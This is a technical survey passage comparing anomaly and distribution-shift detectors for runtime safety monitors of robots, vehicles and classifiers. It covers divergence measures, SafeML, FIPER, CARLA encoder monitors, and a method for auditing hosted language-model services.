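*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that improving a density model can make it a worse detector. When the researchers degraded a Gaussian model by gradually moving its covariance towards the identity matrix, detection improved at every step. A one-dimensional example shows why. If all anomalies lie to the right of the normal data, a Gaussian centred far to the left ranks them better than a correctly centred one, even though it fits the normal data very poorly. The paper also reports that a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, can fail catastrophically at detection, and rejects generative models as a principled solution.

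Several groups have therefore stopped relying on raw likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) trains a flow model, which transforms random noise into data, then runs it backwards on a new input and tests whether the result looks like the same kind of noise. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still uses likelihood but starts from the entropic explanation. It also cites work on why the paradox rarely appears in tabular data. A robot's log of speeds, distances and actions resembles a table more than a photograph, so the image results may exaggerate the risk of the paradox for monitors that use these logs.

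*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the earlier replies for reducing a model to one or a few numbers. Its method uses the likelihood at every node of a layered model and, like a KL window score, scores a batch of observations rather than a single case. Nobody in this debate has shown that one score works across all kinds of data.

### Detectors based on distance to the reference

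Density-based and distance-based detectors for single observations ask how far a new observation lies from the nominal record.

- A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance from the observation to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference.
- A kernel density detector uses the surprisal under a kernel density estimate.
- A Mahalanobis detector uses (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), the squared distance from the reference mean μ after scaling by the covariance matrix Σ.

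Under a Gaussian reference, an observation's surprisal is half its squared Mahalanobis distance from the reference mean, plus a constant, so the two scores rank observations identically. If p and q are both Gaussian with the same covariance, D(p‖q) is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between their means. For instance, the earlier rise in the robot's mean speed gave a divergence of 0.5 nats, which corresponds to a squared distance of 1.

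All of these detectors fail on the faulty filter. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 25 for faulty readings and 100 for nominal ones. Nearest-neighbour distances also make the faulty readings look more normal, since a faulty reading is typically 11.2 units from a nominal one, whereas two nominal readings are 14.1 units apart. The nearest-neighbour estimate of the KL divergence avoids this failure because it also uses distances between readings within the window, which have shrunk to 7.1. The ratio of the distance to nominal readings to the distance within the window rises from 1 to about 1.6.

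### Distances between two distributions

Other measures compare whole distributions, as KL divergence does.

The squared Hellinger distance is 1 − Σ √(p(x)q(x)), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it is symmetric and always finite.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures the similarity of two observations. The squared MMD between distributions p and q is the average similarity of two observations from p, plus the average similarity of two observations from q, minus twice the average similarity of one observation from p and one from q. The engineer can estimate these averages from a sample of each distribution, without fitting a density.

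The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it requires a distance between behaviours. For the robot, let going, slowing and stopping correspond to speeds of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 metres per second.

The next table gives each measure for two of the robot's faults. The thresholds are approximate and allow a 1% false-alarm rate in windows of 200 independent decisions. The MMD kernel is 1 for two identical actions and 0 otherwise.

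| Measure | Threshold | Dirty sensor | Cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(p‖q), nats | 0.023 | 0.164 | 0.052 |
| Jensen–Shannon, nats | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Squared MMD | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.005 |
| Wasserstein, m/s | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

For small changes, the Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger scores are both about a quarter of the KL divergence, but they differ from it more when a behaviour disappears. The robot that cannot stop scores roughly twice the threshold on KL divergence, three times on Jensen–Shannon and four times on Hellinger, so the symmetric measures partly correct the weakness of D(p‖q) described earlier. With this kernel, MMD usually misses the fault. It adds up squared differences in probability without dividing by how rare each action is, so a loss of five percentage points counts the same for stopping as for going.

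With many variables, a bounded divergence can get so close to its maximum that it barely distinguishes a large fault from a larger one. For the faulty filter, the squared Hellinger distance is already 0.99999. If the standard deviations fell to a quarter instead of a half, it would barely change, while the KL divergence would rise from 31.8 to 91.8 nats.

The Wasserstein distance is the only one of these measures expressed in physical units, here metres per second. If every speed rises by 3 or 5 metres per second, the distance is 3 or 5, whereas the KL divergence is infinite in both cases once the new speeds no longer overlap the old ones. This makes the Wasserstein distance attractive when the size of a deviation matters for safety. But it averages over all readings, so it can miss a rare and dangerous event. A single reading among 200 that is 3 metres per second too fast adds only 0.015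 to the distance.

### SafeML

*SafeML* (2020) proposed monitoring machine-learning classifiers with distances based on cumulative distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions; for the dirty sensor, with actions ordered by speed, it is 0.20. The Kuiper distance adds the largest gap in each direction, and the Anderson–Darling distance gives extra weight to the tails. *SafeML* also tried the Wasserstein distance and a combination of the Wasserstein and Anderson–Darling distances, but did not use KL divergence for monitoring.

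During training, the system stores statistics of the input features for each class. In operation, it collects unlabelled inputs in a buffer until it has enough to compare with the stored statistics. If the distance is small, the system continues to rely on the classifier. If it is large, the system switches to an alternative or calls a human, for example by prompting a driver to take over the car.

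Evidence that the distances can estimate a classifier's accuracy is mixed. On a simple synthetic dataset, four good classifiers had minimum accuracies between 97% and 99.6%, and most of their distance-based estimates were also above 90%. The fifth classifier was right only 51% of the time in its worst test, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was 77% and the combined-distance estimate was 99%. The method therefore overestimated accuracy most for the least accurate classifier. These tests used held-out points from the same dataset, so they involved no deliberate distribution shift either.

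On recorded network attacks, the distances correlated with the type of traffic. The researchers judged Kolmogorov–Smirnov the most effective overall but called the study preliminary. They note that some classifiers stay accurate when their inputs shift, and for these a large distance does not mean low accuracy. Because the distances treat each feature separately, they also miss changes in how the features relate to one another.

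### Cross-entropy against KL divergence in time series

Barz, Rodner and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Regions of Maximal Divergence for Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection*, compared average surprisal and KL divergence directly. Their method fits two distributions for every interval of a recording within chosen size limits, one to the data inside the interval and one to the data outside it. It then ranks the intervals by a measure of the difference between the two distributions.

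Barz and colleagues compared anomaly scores, including KL divergence and cross-entropy, on 1,100 synthetic time series containing 1,900 anomalies, such as shifted means, larger swings and faster oscillations. Cross-entropy performed best. They attribute this to the small number of observations inside each interval, which makes the interval's distribution, p, hard to estimate. Cross-entropy depends less on p. With Gaussian models, the KL formula, unlike cross-entropy, contains the term −½ log|Σ_p|, which becomes large when a short interval happens to have little variation. They warn that cross-entropy may do worse on real data, where entropy varies more than in their synthetic set.

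The direction of the divergence strongly affected which intervals ranked highest. With D(q‖p), the top-ranked intervals were all the minimum allowed length and had very little variance, because the formula divides by the variance inside the interval. In one example, their scores were about 100 times those from D(p‖q). Averaging the two directions didn't help because the larger one dominated. D(p‖q) also favours short intervals because of estimator bias, which the researchers corrected by multiplying the divergence by twice the interval's length.

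Accounting for change over time was as important as the choice of divergence measure. Barz and colleagues added several earlier readings to each observation so that the Gaussian models could represent how the signal changes. The Gaussian version then beat the best detector of individual points by 286% in average precision, which reflects how well the ranking places true anomalies first. Without the earlier readings, it did no better than those detectors.

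A one-minute traffic video shows the effect of the entropy term. Cars or people were moving for 26 seconds, and the street was empty for 34. The KL score flagged about ten seconds in which nothing moved, because a still scene has very low entropy. Cross-entropy flagged the two busiest periods. Both found a group of two pedestrians and a cyclist, but cross-entropy located them more precisely. Neither result is wrong, since the recording does not determine whether traffic or an empty street is normal. For a safety monitor, though, an alarm when nothing is moving would usually be a nuisance.

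Fifty years of North Sea weather data gave a similar result. Nearly all of the 50 highest KL scores came from storms, including the one that caused the 1962 Hamburg flood, which killed 340 people. Four came from periods of extreme calm, which were also unusual but posed little danger to ships.

### Centred surprisal for hosted language models

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of score to audit companies that host other developers' language models. A customer who pays for a particular model may receive an older version, a compressed copy or a different model. The auditors can see the probabilities from a trusted copy, but the hosted service returns only text.

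Their first test uses a KL window score. They send each of 12 fixed prompts to the service many times, sort the replies into categories, and estimate the divergence of the reply frequencies from the trusted copy's probabilities. They merge rare categories, which can only reduce the true divergence, and subtract the score that a faithful service would get by chance.

The second test uses centred surprisal. The service writes a sequence of 500 tokens. At each position the trusted copy provides its distribution q for the next token, and the auditors compute

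−log q(token) − H(q)

The score is the absolute value of this quantity's average over the sequence. The quantity averages zero if the service follows the trusted copy. If the service follows p instead, the expected value at each position is D(p‖q) + H(p) − H(q). Lower entropy in p can therefore offset the divergence, as it can in a typicality test. Wu and colleagues state that the score is not a KL estimate. Its advantage is that it can be computed over a long text, where no context occurs twice and p cannot be estimated by counting.

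Both tests were run on seven services offering a DeepSeek model. The official service had a KL score of −0.0007 nats after the correction, which is consistent with zero. The other six scored between 0.12 and 0.57 nats, and the KL test rejected all of them as faithful copies on those prompts. Centred surprisal ranked the services differently. The service with the largest KL score had a highest run of 0.029 nats, below the official service's highest run of 0.035. Another had the lowest median but occasional runs near 0.050. The two tests used different prompts, so the entropy term can't fully explain these disagreements.

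Neither score tracked accuracy on difficult science questions. The service with the largest centred-surprisal values passed 82.6% of the quarter of command-line tasks that required the least model output, and 13.6% of the quarter that required the most. Wu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, because they ran the audit and the tasks at different times, and timeouts or rate limits could also have caused failures. An unfaithful copy may also perform a task as well as the original, or better.

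### OOD-RL-Bench

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) is a benchmark for detecting abnormal conditions in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy by trial and error. None of its eight detectors is a KL score, so it doesn't show how KL scores compare with other detectors.

The demonstration uses a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. The researchers fitted each detector to 30 normal runs, then tested it on nine kinds of fault, with 20 new runs for each. The fault began a third of the way through each run. Some faults altered the recorded observations, for example by adding noise or replacing readings with earlier ones. Others changed the live simulation, for example by making an engine command stick.

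Mittag and colleagues computed the AUROC by comparing scores after the fault with scores from normal runs at the same time steps. The delay in the table is the average number of steps until the first alarm, or 334 if the detector never raised one. The false-positive column gives the share of normal scores that exceed a threshold low enough to catch 95% of abnormal scores.

| Detector | AUROC | False positives | Delay |
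|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics model | 87.4% | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 83.9% | 38.4% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 73.0% | 60.9% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 72.0% | 64.2% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 70.5% | 66.8% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9% | 74.3% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 53.9% | 74.2% | 262 |
| CUSUM | 49.5% | 80.6% | 146 |

The learned dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses the prediction error as its score. It ranked cases best but was the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score from held-out normal data. The time-series detector, which summarises a rolling window by statistics such as means, variances and slopes, was nearly as accurate and far quicker to raise one. Ensemble disagreement measures how much several predictors differ, an autoencoder's score is its error in reconstructing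 an input, and Lyapunov divergence measures how fast similar trajectories separate. The CUSUM detector adds up deviations from a nominal average, so its poor result is weak evidence about the likelihood-ratio version described earlier.

Kernel density was best when the fault moved the spacecraft into unfamiliar states, with an AUROC of 99.7% for a sudden change in the state distribution and 91.9% for the stuck engine command. Delayed observations, each of which is ordinary by itself, were much harder to detect, and the best detector reached only 69.7%. For a fault that altered the spacecraft's movement only when the main engine fired, the best AUROC was only 63.6%.

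A KL window score over states would probably have the same strengths as kernel density and miss most of the delay, since the delayed states have nearly the same distribution as the originals. Comparing transitions, or states together with actions, might work better. These predictions are based on the formulas and have not been tested on the benchmark.

The need to compare scores at equal times also applies to KL monitors. On completely normal runs, the Lyapunov score rose so consistently during the flight that it separated early from late steps with an AUROC of 81%. Comparing scores at equal times lowered its average AUROC from 90.1% to 53.9%. A KL monitor with one reference for the whole flight could also mistake normal changes over time for anomalies, because a healthy spacecraft behaves differently near the ground. The results come from one policy in one simple simulation, so they are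 better evidence of this problem than of which detector to choose.

### What each method compares, needs and misses

| Method | Compares | Needs | Misses or underweights |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL window score, D(p‖q) | Recent behaviour with the reference | A window long enough to estimate p | Brief faults and behaviour that has vanished |
| Surprisal | One observation with a model of q | A density or probability model | Faults that make behaviour more predictable |
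| Typicality or centred surprisal | Average surprisal with its nominal value | The same model and its entropy | Faults whose entropy change offsets the divergence |
| Likelihood ratio | The reference model with a background model | A background suited to the likely faults | Faults that the background fits even worse |
| Mahalanobis distance | One observation with the reference mean | A mean and covariance matrix | Reduced variation and non-Gaussian structure |
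| Nearest neighbours, kernel density | One observation with nearby reference data | Stored data and a meaningful scale | Ordinary observations in unusual proportions |
| Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger | Two distributions, symmetrically | Estimates of both | Differences in severity once overlap is small |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Two samples | A kernel suited to the hazard | Changes to which the kernel gives little weight |
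| Wasserstein distance | Two distributions | A distance between behaviours | Rare events, even severe ones |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov and related distances | Cumulative distributions of one variable | An ordered variable and a buffer | Changes in how variables relate |
| Learned dynamics model | The next state with a prediction | Training data on actions and their effects | Bad decisions under normal dynamics |

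## What happens when conditions change but the system remains safe?

Suppose it rained for 10% of the delivery robot's operating time while engineers recorded the reference, and it now rains for 50%. The robot acts exactly as before in each kind of weather. A monitor that compares weather and actions together still gives it a score of 0.51 nats, about three times the score of the robot with the dirty sensor. The increase in rain is a distribution shift, which means the robot now runs in different conditions from those in which the engineers collected the reference.

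### Splitting the divergence

Let s be the state, here the weather, and a the action. The joint probability p(s, a) equals p(s) times p(a | s), so the logarithm of p/q separates into two terms. Averaging them over p gives the chain rule:

D(p(s, a)‖q(s, a)) = D(p(s)‖q(s)) + Σ p(s) D(p(a | s)‖q(a | s))

The first part measures how much the conditions have changed, and the second measures how much behaviour has changed in given conditions. In the rain example, the conditions part is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.51 nats, and the behavioural part is zero. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) uses mutual information to make the same split for prediction models, and calls the parts covariate shift and concept shift.

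Neither part can be negative. *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this fact to prove that recording more variables cannot lower the joint divergence. If an engineer adds temperature and time of day to the robot's record, more kinds of harmless change can therefore trigger an alarm.

Leaving the weather out of the record doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose that in rain the robot goes in 60% of its decisions, slows in 30% and stops in 10%. If the share of decisions made in rain rises from 10% to 50%, the robot's overall frequencies move from 70%, 25% and 5% to 65.6%, 27.2% and 7.2%, a divergence of 0.007 nats. *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) proves that a shift passed on in this way can't exceed the shift in its cause, which here is the 0.51-nat change in how often it rains.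 The 0.007 nats is too small to matter in a window of 200 decisions, where the 1% threshold is 0.023 nats. In a window of 2,000, the threshold is 0.0023 nats, and the monitor would usually raise an alarm about a healthy robot.

### Scoring actions given the state

The remedy is to use only the behavioural part as the score. The monitor computes the divergence between the robot's actions in each state and the reference for that state, then averages these divergences, weighting each state by how often it occurs in the window. The transition score described earlier does this with the previous action as the state.

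Scoring behaviour separately from conditions avoids false alarms and also makes some faults easier to detect. Rain usually lasts much longer than 200 seconds, so most windows are entirely wet or entirely dry. The conditions part of the score is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, in a wet window and 0.11 nats in a dry one. About one healthy window in ten is wet in the reference season, so a joint score needs a threshold above 2.30 nats to keep false alarms at 1%. The robot with the dirty sensor has a joint score of about 0.29 nats in dry weather, so a monitor using the joint score would miss it. The behavioural part of its score is 0.19 nats, which is eight times the dry-window threshold of 0.023 nats.

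A dangerous change in a rare state can still have little effect on the average. In the earlier example, a policy that kept going when a person stepped in front of the robot had a divergence of 2.08 nats in that state. If the state accounts for 1% of decisions, it adds only about 0.02 nats to the score. An engineer who knows about the hazard can give that state its own score and threshold, but a window of 200 decisions will contain only about two from that state.

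The source of the monitor's state data also matters. Suppose the robot stops whenever its sensor reports an obstacle, and dirt on the sensor raises the share of decisions with such a report from 5% to 20%. The robot responds to each report as it always did, so the extra stops add nothing to the behavioural part. The extra reports add 0.14 nats to the conditions part, as a busier street could. To distinguish the two causes, the monitor needs information that doesn't come from the dirty sensor.

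### Kinds of shift in autonomous systems

In their October 2025 survey, Hodge and colleagues classify shifts by what changes in the inputs and their correct labels. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not, as when a vision model trained on daytime images runs at night. In a concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but their correct labels change. In a label shift, some labels become more or less common, but the inputs with a given label look the same.

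The "labels" in these definitions are correct answers, whereas the chain rule above uses the robot's actual actions. Suppose a city starts requiring delivery robots to give way at every crossing. The correct action has changed, which is a concept shift, but a robot that carries on as before still has a behavioural score of zero.

Covariate shifts aren't always harmless. Hodge and colleagues say they can come from more fog or rain than the designers expected, but also from blurred cameras or a software module that calculates temperature in Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. Other shifts may change both inputs and labels, such as when a hospital robot starts working with patients instead of staff, or a self-driving car takes a tunnel because a bridge is closed.

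For reinforcement learning, the survey instead distinguishes sensory shifts, which change what the system observes but not how the environment responds to its actions, from semantic shifts, which change the response itself, for example through less friction on the tyres. A score based only on states and actions can miss a semantic shift, but the chain rule can add a third part, the divergence of the next state given the current state and action. Suppose a stop command halts the delivery robot within a second 95% of the time in normal conditions, but only 60% of the time on ice. This adds 0.56 nats per stop command, or 0.028 nats per decision if 5% of the robot's decisions are to stop. The robot may still decide to stop as often as before, in which case only the third part reflects the danger.

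### States outside the reference

The engineer can score actions given the state only if the reference contains that state. If the robot meets snow for the first time, q(snow) is zero, the conditions part of the divergence is infinite, and the record has no actions in snow to compare against. The engineer can fit a model that predicts actions from the weather, but its predictions for snow are extrapolations.

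The score can depend heavily on the model used to extrapolate from the reference. Suppose that in the reference data the robot stops in 5% of decisions when it is dry and in 10% when rain falls at 5 millimetres an hour, and that the data include no heavier rain. A straight line through these two points predicts 25% at 20 millimetres an hour, while a logistic curve through them predicts 51%. Both models fit the two points exactly, so the data can't be used to determine which is right. If the robot stops in 51% of its decisions in the heavier rain, its score is zero under the logistic model and 0.16 nats under the linear one, which is roughly the dirty sensor's score against the original reference.

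*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) avoids the extrapolation by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Applied to the robot, the method would train two classifiers to tell current data from reference data, one using the state alone and the other using both state and action. The improvement in prediction on held-out data from adding the action estimates the behavioural part of the divergence. With equal amounts of current and reference data, the state and behavioural parts together can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

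For the change in rain, the conditions part is 0.10 nats, so the behavioural part can be as high as 0.59. A behavioural score near zero is therefore informative. For a window recorded entirely in snow, the conditions part is already 0.69 nats, so the behavioural part must be zero whatever the robot does. Oda therefore treats a low behavioural score as inconclusive when the conditions part is large, and recommends deferring the decision.

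In Oda's simulations, the method's score stayed within 0.002 of zero as two sets of inputs moved apart while the relation between inputs and labels stayed the same. A rival method trained a predictor on each dataset and applied it to the other. Its score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 because each predictor had to extrapolate. These tests used labelled datasets, not logs of robot behaviour, so they support the logic of separating input changes from changes in the input-label relation more than they support using the method in a robot.

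### Alarms for harmful shifts

A robot can cause more harm when conditions change, even if its behaviour doesn't. Suppose it has five times as many near misses per hour in rain as in dry weather. If rain goes from 10% to 50% of its operating time, its overall near-miss rate rises by a factor of 2.1, while its behavioural score stays at zero.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that the important distinction for alarms is between harmful and benign shifts, not between covariate and label shifts. Their method monitors the average of a chosen loss, such as a model's error rate. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the current loss exceeds an upper bound on the original loss by more than a tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false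 alarm stays below a set level even if the monitor checks after each observation.

The method requires that outcomes eventually be known for at least some cases. This is manageable for a classifier whose errors are soon discovered, but harder for a robot that rarely collides. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, it takes about 18,000 observations to show with 97.5% confidence that the original rate is at most one percentage point above its estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that other bounds are tighter when the loss varies little. A KL monitor, by contrast, can raise an alarm before any harm occurs.

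*WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) proposes a monitor that adapts to mild shifts in the inputs. In its example, a model predicts a patient's risk of sepsis from age. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, whom the training data represent well, the monitor gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble them and does not raise an alarm. It does raise one if the patients are much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe makes infections more severe in children. A second monitor, which uses only the inputs, helps identify the cause of an alarm.

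The same weighting could adapt the robot's threshold to the wetter season. Each of the ten rainy deliveries in the calibration set of 100 would count five times, and each dry one 0.56 times. The threshold would be less precise, because the weighted set would carry only about as much information as 36 equally weighted deliveries. Weighting cannot adapt the threshold to snow if none of the 100 deliveries took place in it.

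### Fixed, rolling and approved references

If a change in conditions is permanent, the engineer may prefer to update the reference. A rolling reference does this automatically by comparing each new period with a recent one, such as the previous week. The monitor stops raising alarms about the rainy season once the reference contains enough data from rainy days.

However, a rolling reference also adapts to slow drift. Suppose the robot's mean speed rises from 1.2 to 1.4 metres per second in ten weekly steps of 0.02, each a tenth of the standard deviation. Each week diverges from the previous one by only 0.005 nats, while the final week diverges from a fixed reference by 0.5 nats, as in the earlier example. The ten weekly scores sum to only 0.05 nats because the divergence grows with the square of the shift. With 200 independent readings a week, a comparison of consecutive weeks at the 1%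 false-alarm level detects any one step only about 6% of the time.

Sudden faults can also disappear from the score. If nobody cleans the robot's dirty sensor, the extra stops become part of the next reference and the score falls back towards zero. With a fixed reference, both kinds of change stay visible, but harmless changes also keep triggering alarms.

Stocco and Tonella tested a more selective update in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*. Their monitor was an autoencoder that raised an alarm when it reconstructed a simulated car's camera image badly. If the driving system seemed to be working properly, the framework treated the alarm as a likely false positive and added the image to the monitor's training data. They tried two signs that the system was working properly. One was low uncertainty in the driving network, measured by repeating its prediction with random parts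 of the network switched off. The other was a distance of less than 1.5 metres from the centre of the road.

After retraining, the false-positive rate fell from 5.12% to 0.09% in ordinary weather and from 13.48% to 1.05% in light rain. The uncertainty measure identified 134 of the 143 likely false alarms in light rain, while distance from the centre of the road identified 65. Measuring uncertainty took so much computation that the researchers limited the car to 15 miles per hour, half the speed used to collect the training data.

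The monitor detected failures both before and after retraining, but there were only two failures, so the study provides little evidence that the update preserved its sensitivity. The selection rule also relies on the monitored system. Stocco and Tonella warn that if the car behaves reasonably on an input that should count as anomalous, adding that input can make the monitor less sensitive to similar ones. A driving network that produces wrong outputs with high confidence could reduce its monitor's sensitivity in the same way.

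With a human-approved reference, an engineer examines the flagged behaviour and decides whether to add it to the reference. This fits the practice Hodge and colleagues describe, in which developers maintain the evidence for a system's safety throughout its life and plan how to respond to each monitor alert. Review takes time, and an engineer could approve each of the ten small speed increases without noticing the total. Comparing the behaviour with the original reference as well solves the second problem. If a divergence of 0.1 nats from the original required a full review, the fifth speed increase would trigger one.

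For a safety monitor, an approved reference is usually the best of the three, because a dangerous change can't become part of the reference just by lasting. A rolling reference, used alongside it, can still help detect sudden changes, as long as its low scores don't cancel alarms from the approved one.

### Combining unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions

A monitor can also reduce false alarms from harmless novelty without changing the reference, by requiring a second sign of trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor for robots that learn from human demonstrations. FIPER predicts a failure only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain.

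FIPER measures how unfamiliar an observation is by passing the policy's internal encoding of it through a neural network with fixed random weights. A second network learns to reproduce the first network's output on successful runs. Its error tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations, so FIPER uses that error as the score.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the policy generate a batch of possible plans for the same observation. It sorts the planned positions of the robot's hand into bins at each future step, computes the entropy for each step, and adds up the results. Safe plans can put the hand in positions that are far apart, for example when the robot could pass an obstacle on either side. If 32 plans split evenly between two bins, the entropy is 1 bit however far apart the bins are, compared with 5 bits if every plan falls into a different bin.

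The first score is a prediction error, and the second is the entropy of the current plans, which is calculated without a reference distribution, so neither is a KL divergence. They resemble the two parts of the chain rule because the first concerns conditions and the second concerns actions given those conditions. However, the second score measures how uncertain the actions are, not how much they have changed.

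Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks, including sorting and stacking blocks, and on two tasks with real robots, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They created unfamiliar conditions by changing, for example, the size of the blocks. In the sorting task, the robot still succeeded in 57% of runs under changed conditions, compared with 89% under familiar ones. In the stacking task, it failed in 40% of runs even under familiar conditions.

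These success rates limit how well any detector of unfamiliar conditions could identify failures by itself. A perfect detector that flagged every sorting run with changed conditions and no others would catch 92% of failures but also raise false alarms in 66% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, would be only 63% for sorting and 59% for stacking.

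On average, FIPER's unfamiliarity and uncertainty scores were both higher for failures in familiar conditions than for successes in unfamiliar ones, as a failure detector's scores should be. The gap was smaller for the uncertainty score.

The researchers also compared the AND rule with an OR rule, which raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold. They tried three kinds of threshold, all calibrated on successful runs. The constant threshold and the band use conformal methods to limit false alarms over a whole run, while the stepwise threshold is set separately at each time step and has no such guarantee. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with alarm time as a share of the maximum run length.

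| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| AND | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| AND | Stepwise | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| OR | Band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| OR | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| OR | Stepwise | 100% | 95% | 2% |

With the stepwise threshold, replacing OR with AND cut false alarms from 95% of successful runs to 35%, and the detector still caught 91% of failures. Even 35% would be too high for most robots. Römer and colleagues say the accuracy may be insufficient for some uses, such as an assembly line where false alarms are costly.

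The evidence that both scores are needed is weaker than it looks in the table. In the main comparison, the uncertainty score alone averaged 74% balanced accuracy, and FIPER averaged 78%. On the three simulated tasks, which had 1,500 test runs in total, the two differed by at most one percentage point. Nearly all of the average gain came from the chair-pushing task, where FIPER scored 96% and uncertainty alone 80%, but that task had only 20 test runs. The researchers also chose each method's window length and threshold type using results from these same tasks, which may make all the methods look better than they would on new ones.

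Römer and colleagues also found more false alarms than they had targeted. Averaged over target rates from 1% to 10%, the AND rule raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs with the band and 13% with the constant threshold, both above the highest target. They attribute the excess to the runs with changed conditions, which the guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover.

The AND rule will also miss a failure that raises only one of the scores, such as a robot that confidently does the wrong thing in a familiar place. Römer and colleagues suggest using the OR rule instead where a failure could endanger people. With the constant threshold, the OR rule caught 93% of failures but also raised a false alarm in more than half of the successful runs.

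## How well has it worked on vehicles and robots?

Unlike FIPER, several monitors compute a KL divergence directly, and researchers have tested them on a simulated car, recordings of traffic and robot arms. Some results are good, but the tests are small and rarely measure danger. Most check whether the monitor detected an unfamiliar scene or a robot that failed its task.

### Unfamiliar camera images

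In the CARLA driving simulator, Ramakrishna and colleagues saw a steering network drive a car into a side wall when the rain became heavier than in any training scene. They built their encoder score to detect this kind of change before it causes a crash.

The score comes from a β-variational autoencoder. Training minimises the network's image reconstruction error plus β times the KL divergence of the encoder's output from a standard normal distribution. An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1. A larger β increases the penalty for encoding information about the image in the latent variables. This is intended to make the network use only a few variables, each responding to one feature, such as rain or brightness.

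Ramakrishna and colleagues searched for the settings that best separated the features, and chose β = 1.4 with 30 latent variables. Their best network separated the features only slightly, scoring 0.0018 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then looked for the latent variables most useful to a monitor. Some training scenes differed in rain and others in brightness. For each variable, they computed the divergence ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) on every image, averaged its change from one image to the next within a scene, and kept the five of the 30 variables whose average varied most between scenes. They also picked the variable most sensitive to rain and the one most sensitive to brightness, so that the monitor could help identify which feature had changed.

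During a drive, the monitor converts the average score of the five variables into an alarm:

1. It computes a p-value for each image, which is the share of the 2,000 calibration images that score at least as high.
2. It combines the last 20 p-values into a martingale, M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε·pᵢ^(ε−1) dε.
3. It adds ln M − 14 to a CUSUM total and raises an alarm when the total passes 100.

The martingale behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the p-values will be low. If the images are familiar and independent, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each factor ε·pᵢ^(ε−1) then averages 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. Twenty p-values of 0.5 give a log martingale of −2.1, and twenty of 0.05 give 16.3. A single extreme image has little effect, since changing one of the twenty p-values from 0.5 to 0.0005 only raises the log martingale from −2.1 to −1.3.

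If the images were independent, the log martingale for a given window would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 14. But successive camera images are far from independent, so this calculation doesn't give the monitor's real false-alarm rate. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose the values 14 and 100 by trial and error, based on the false alarms in several test runs.

A separate change-point detector looks for abrupt changes during a drive. It averages the KL score over the last 20 images, subtracts 0.75 and adds the result to another CUSUM total. The total therefore rises whenever the average exceeds this fixed level, although the researchers intended the detector to compare each image with the ones before it. The detector identified both the start and the end of a 20-second bright spell, with a delay of about 11 images, or just under a second.

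### Results in CARLA and on nuImages

The main CARLA test used five 20-second scenes of 260 images each. One scene was ordinary. The other four left the training range after two seconds because of a change in the rain, the brightness, both, or the road. When the monitor raised an alarm, the car switched from the steering network to the simulator's autopilot.

The monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.0% on three of the scenes. Its average delay was 12.6 images, or about one second. On one processor core, the monitor took 74 milliseconds to check an image, just under the 77 milliseconds between images. Versions that used every latent variable took around 400 milliseconds or more and were less accurate.

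An F1 of 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because 234 of the 260 images in each altered scene were abnormal. An alarm that never switched off would get an F1 of 95% on such a scene, and 75% on the three test scenes together. The monitor did clearly better than such an alarm. A one-second delay alone would lower an otherwise perfect detector's F1 to about 97%, so the monitor probably made few other errors.

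The delay would matter more at real road speeds. The simulated car moved at 0.5 metres per second, slower than a person walks, and covered half a metre before the alarm. At 50 kilometres per hour, it would have covered 13 metres. The autopilot also used information from the simulator that no real car has, so the test shows little about whether a real car could recover after the alarm.

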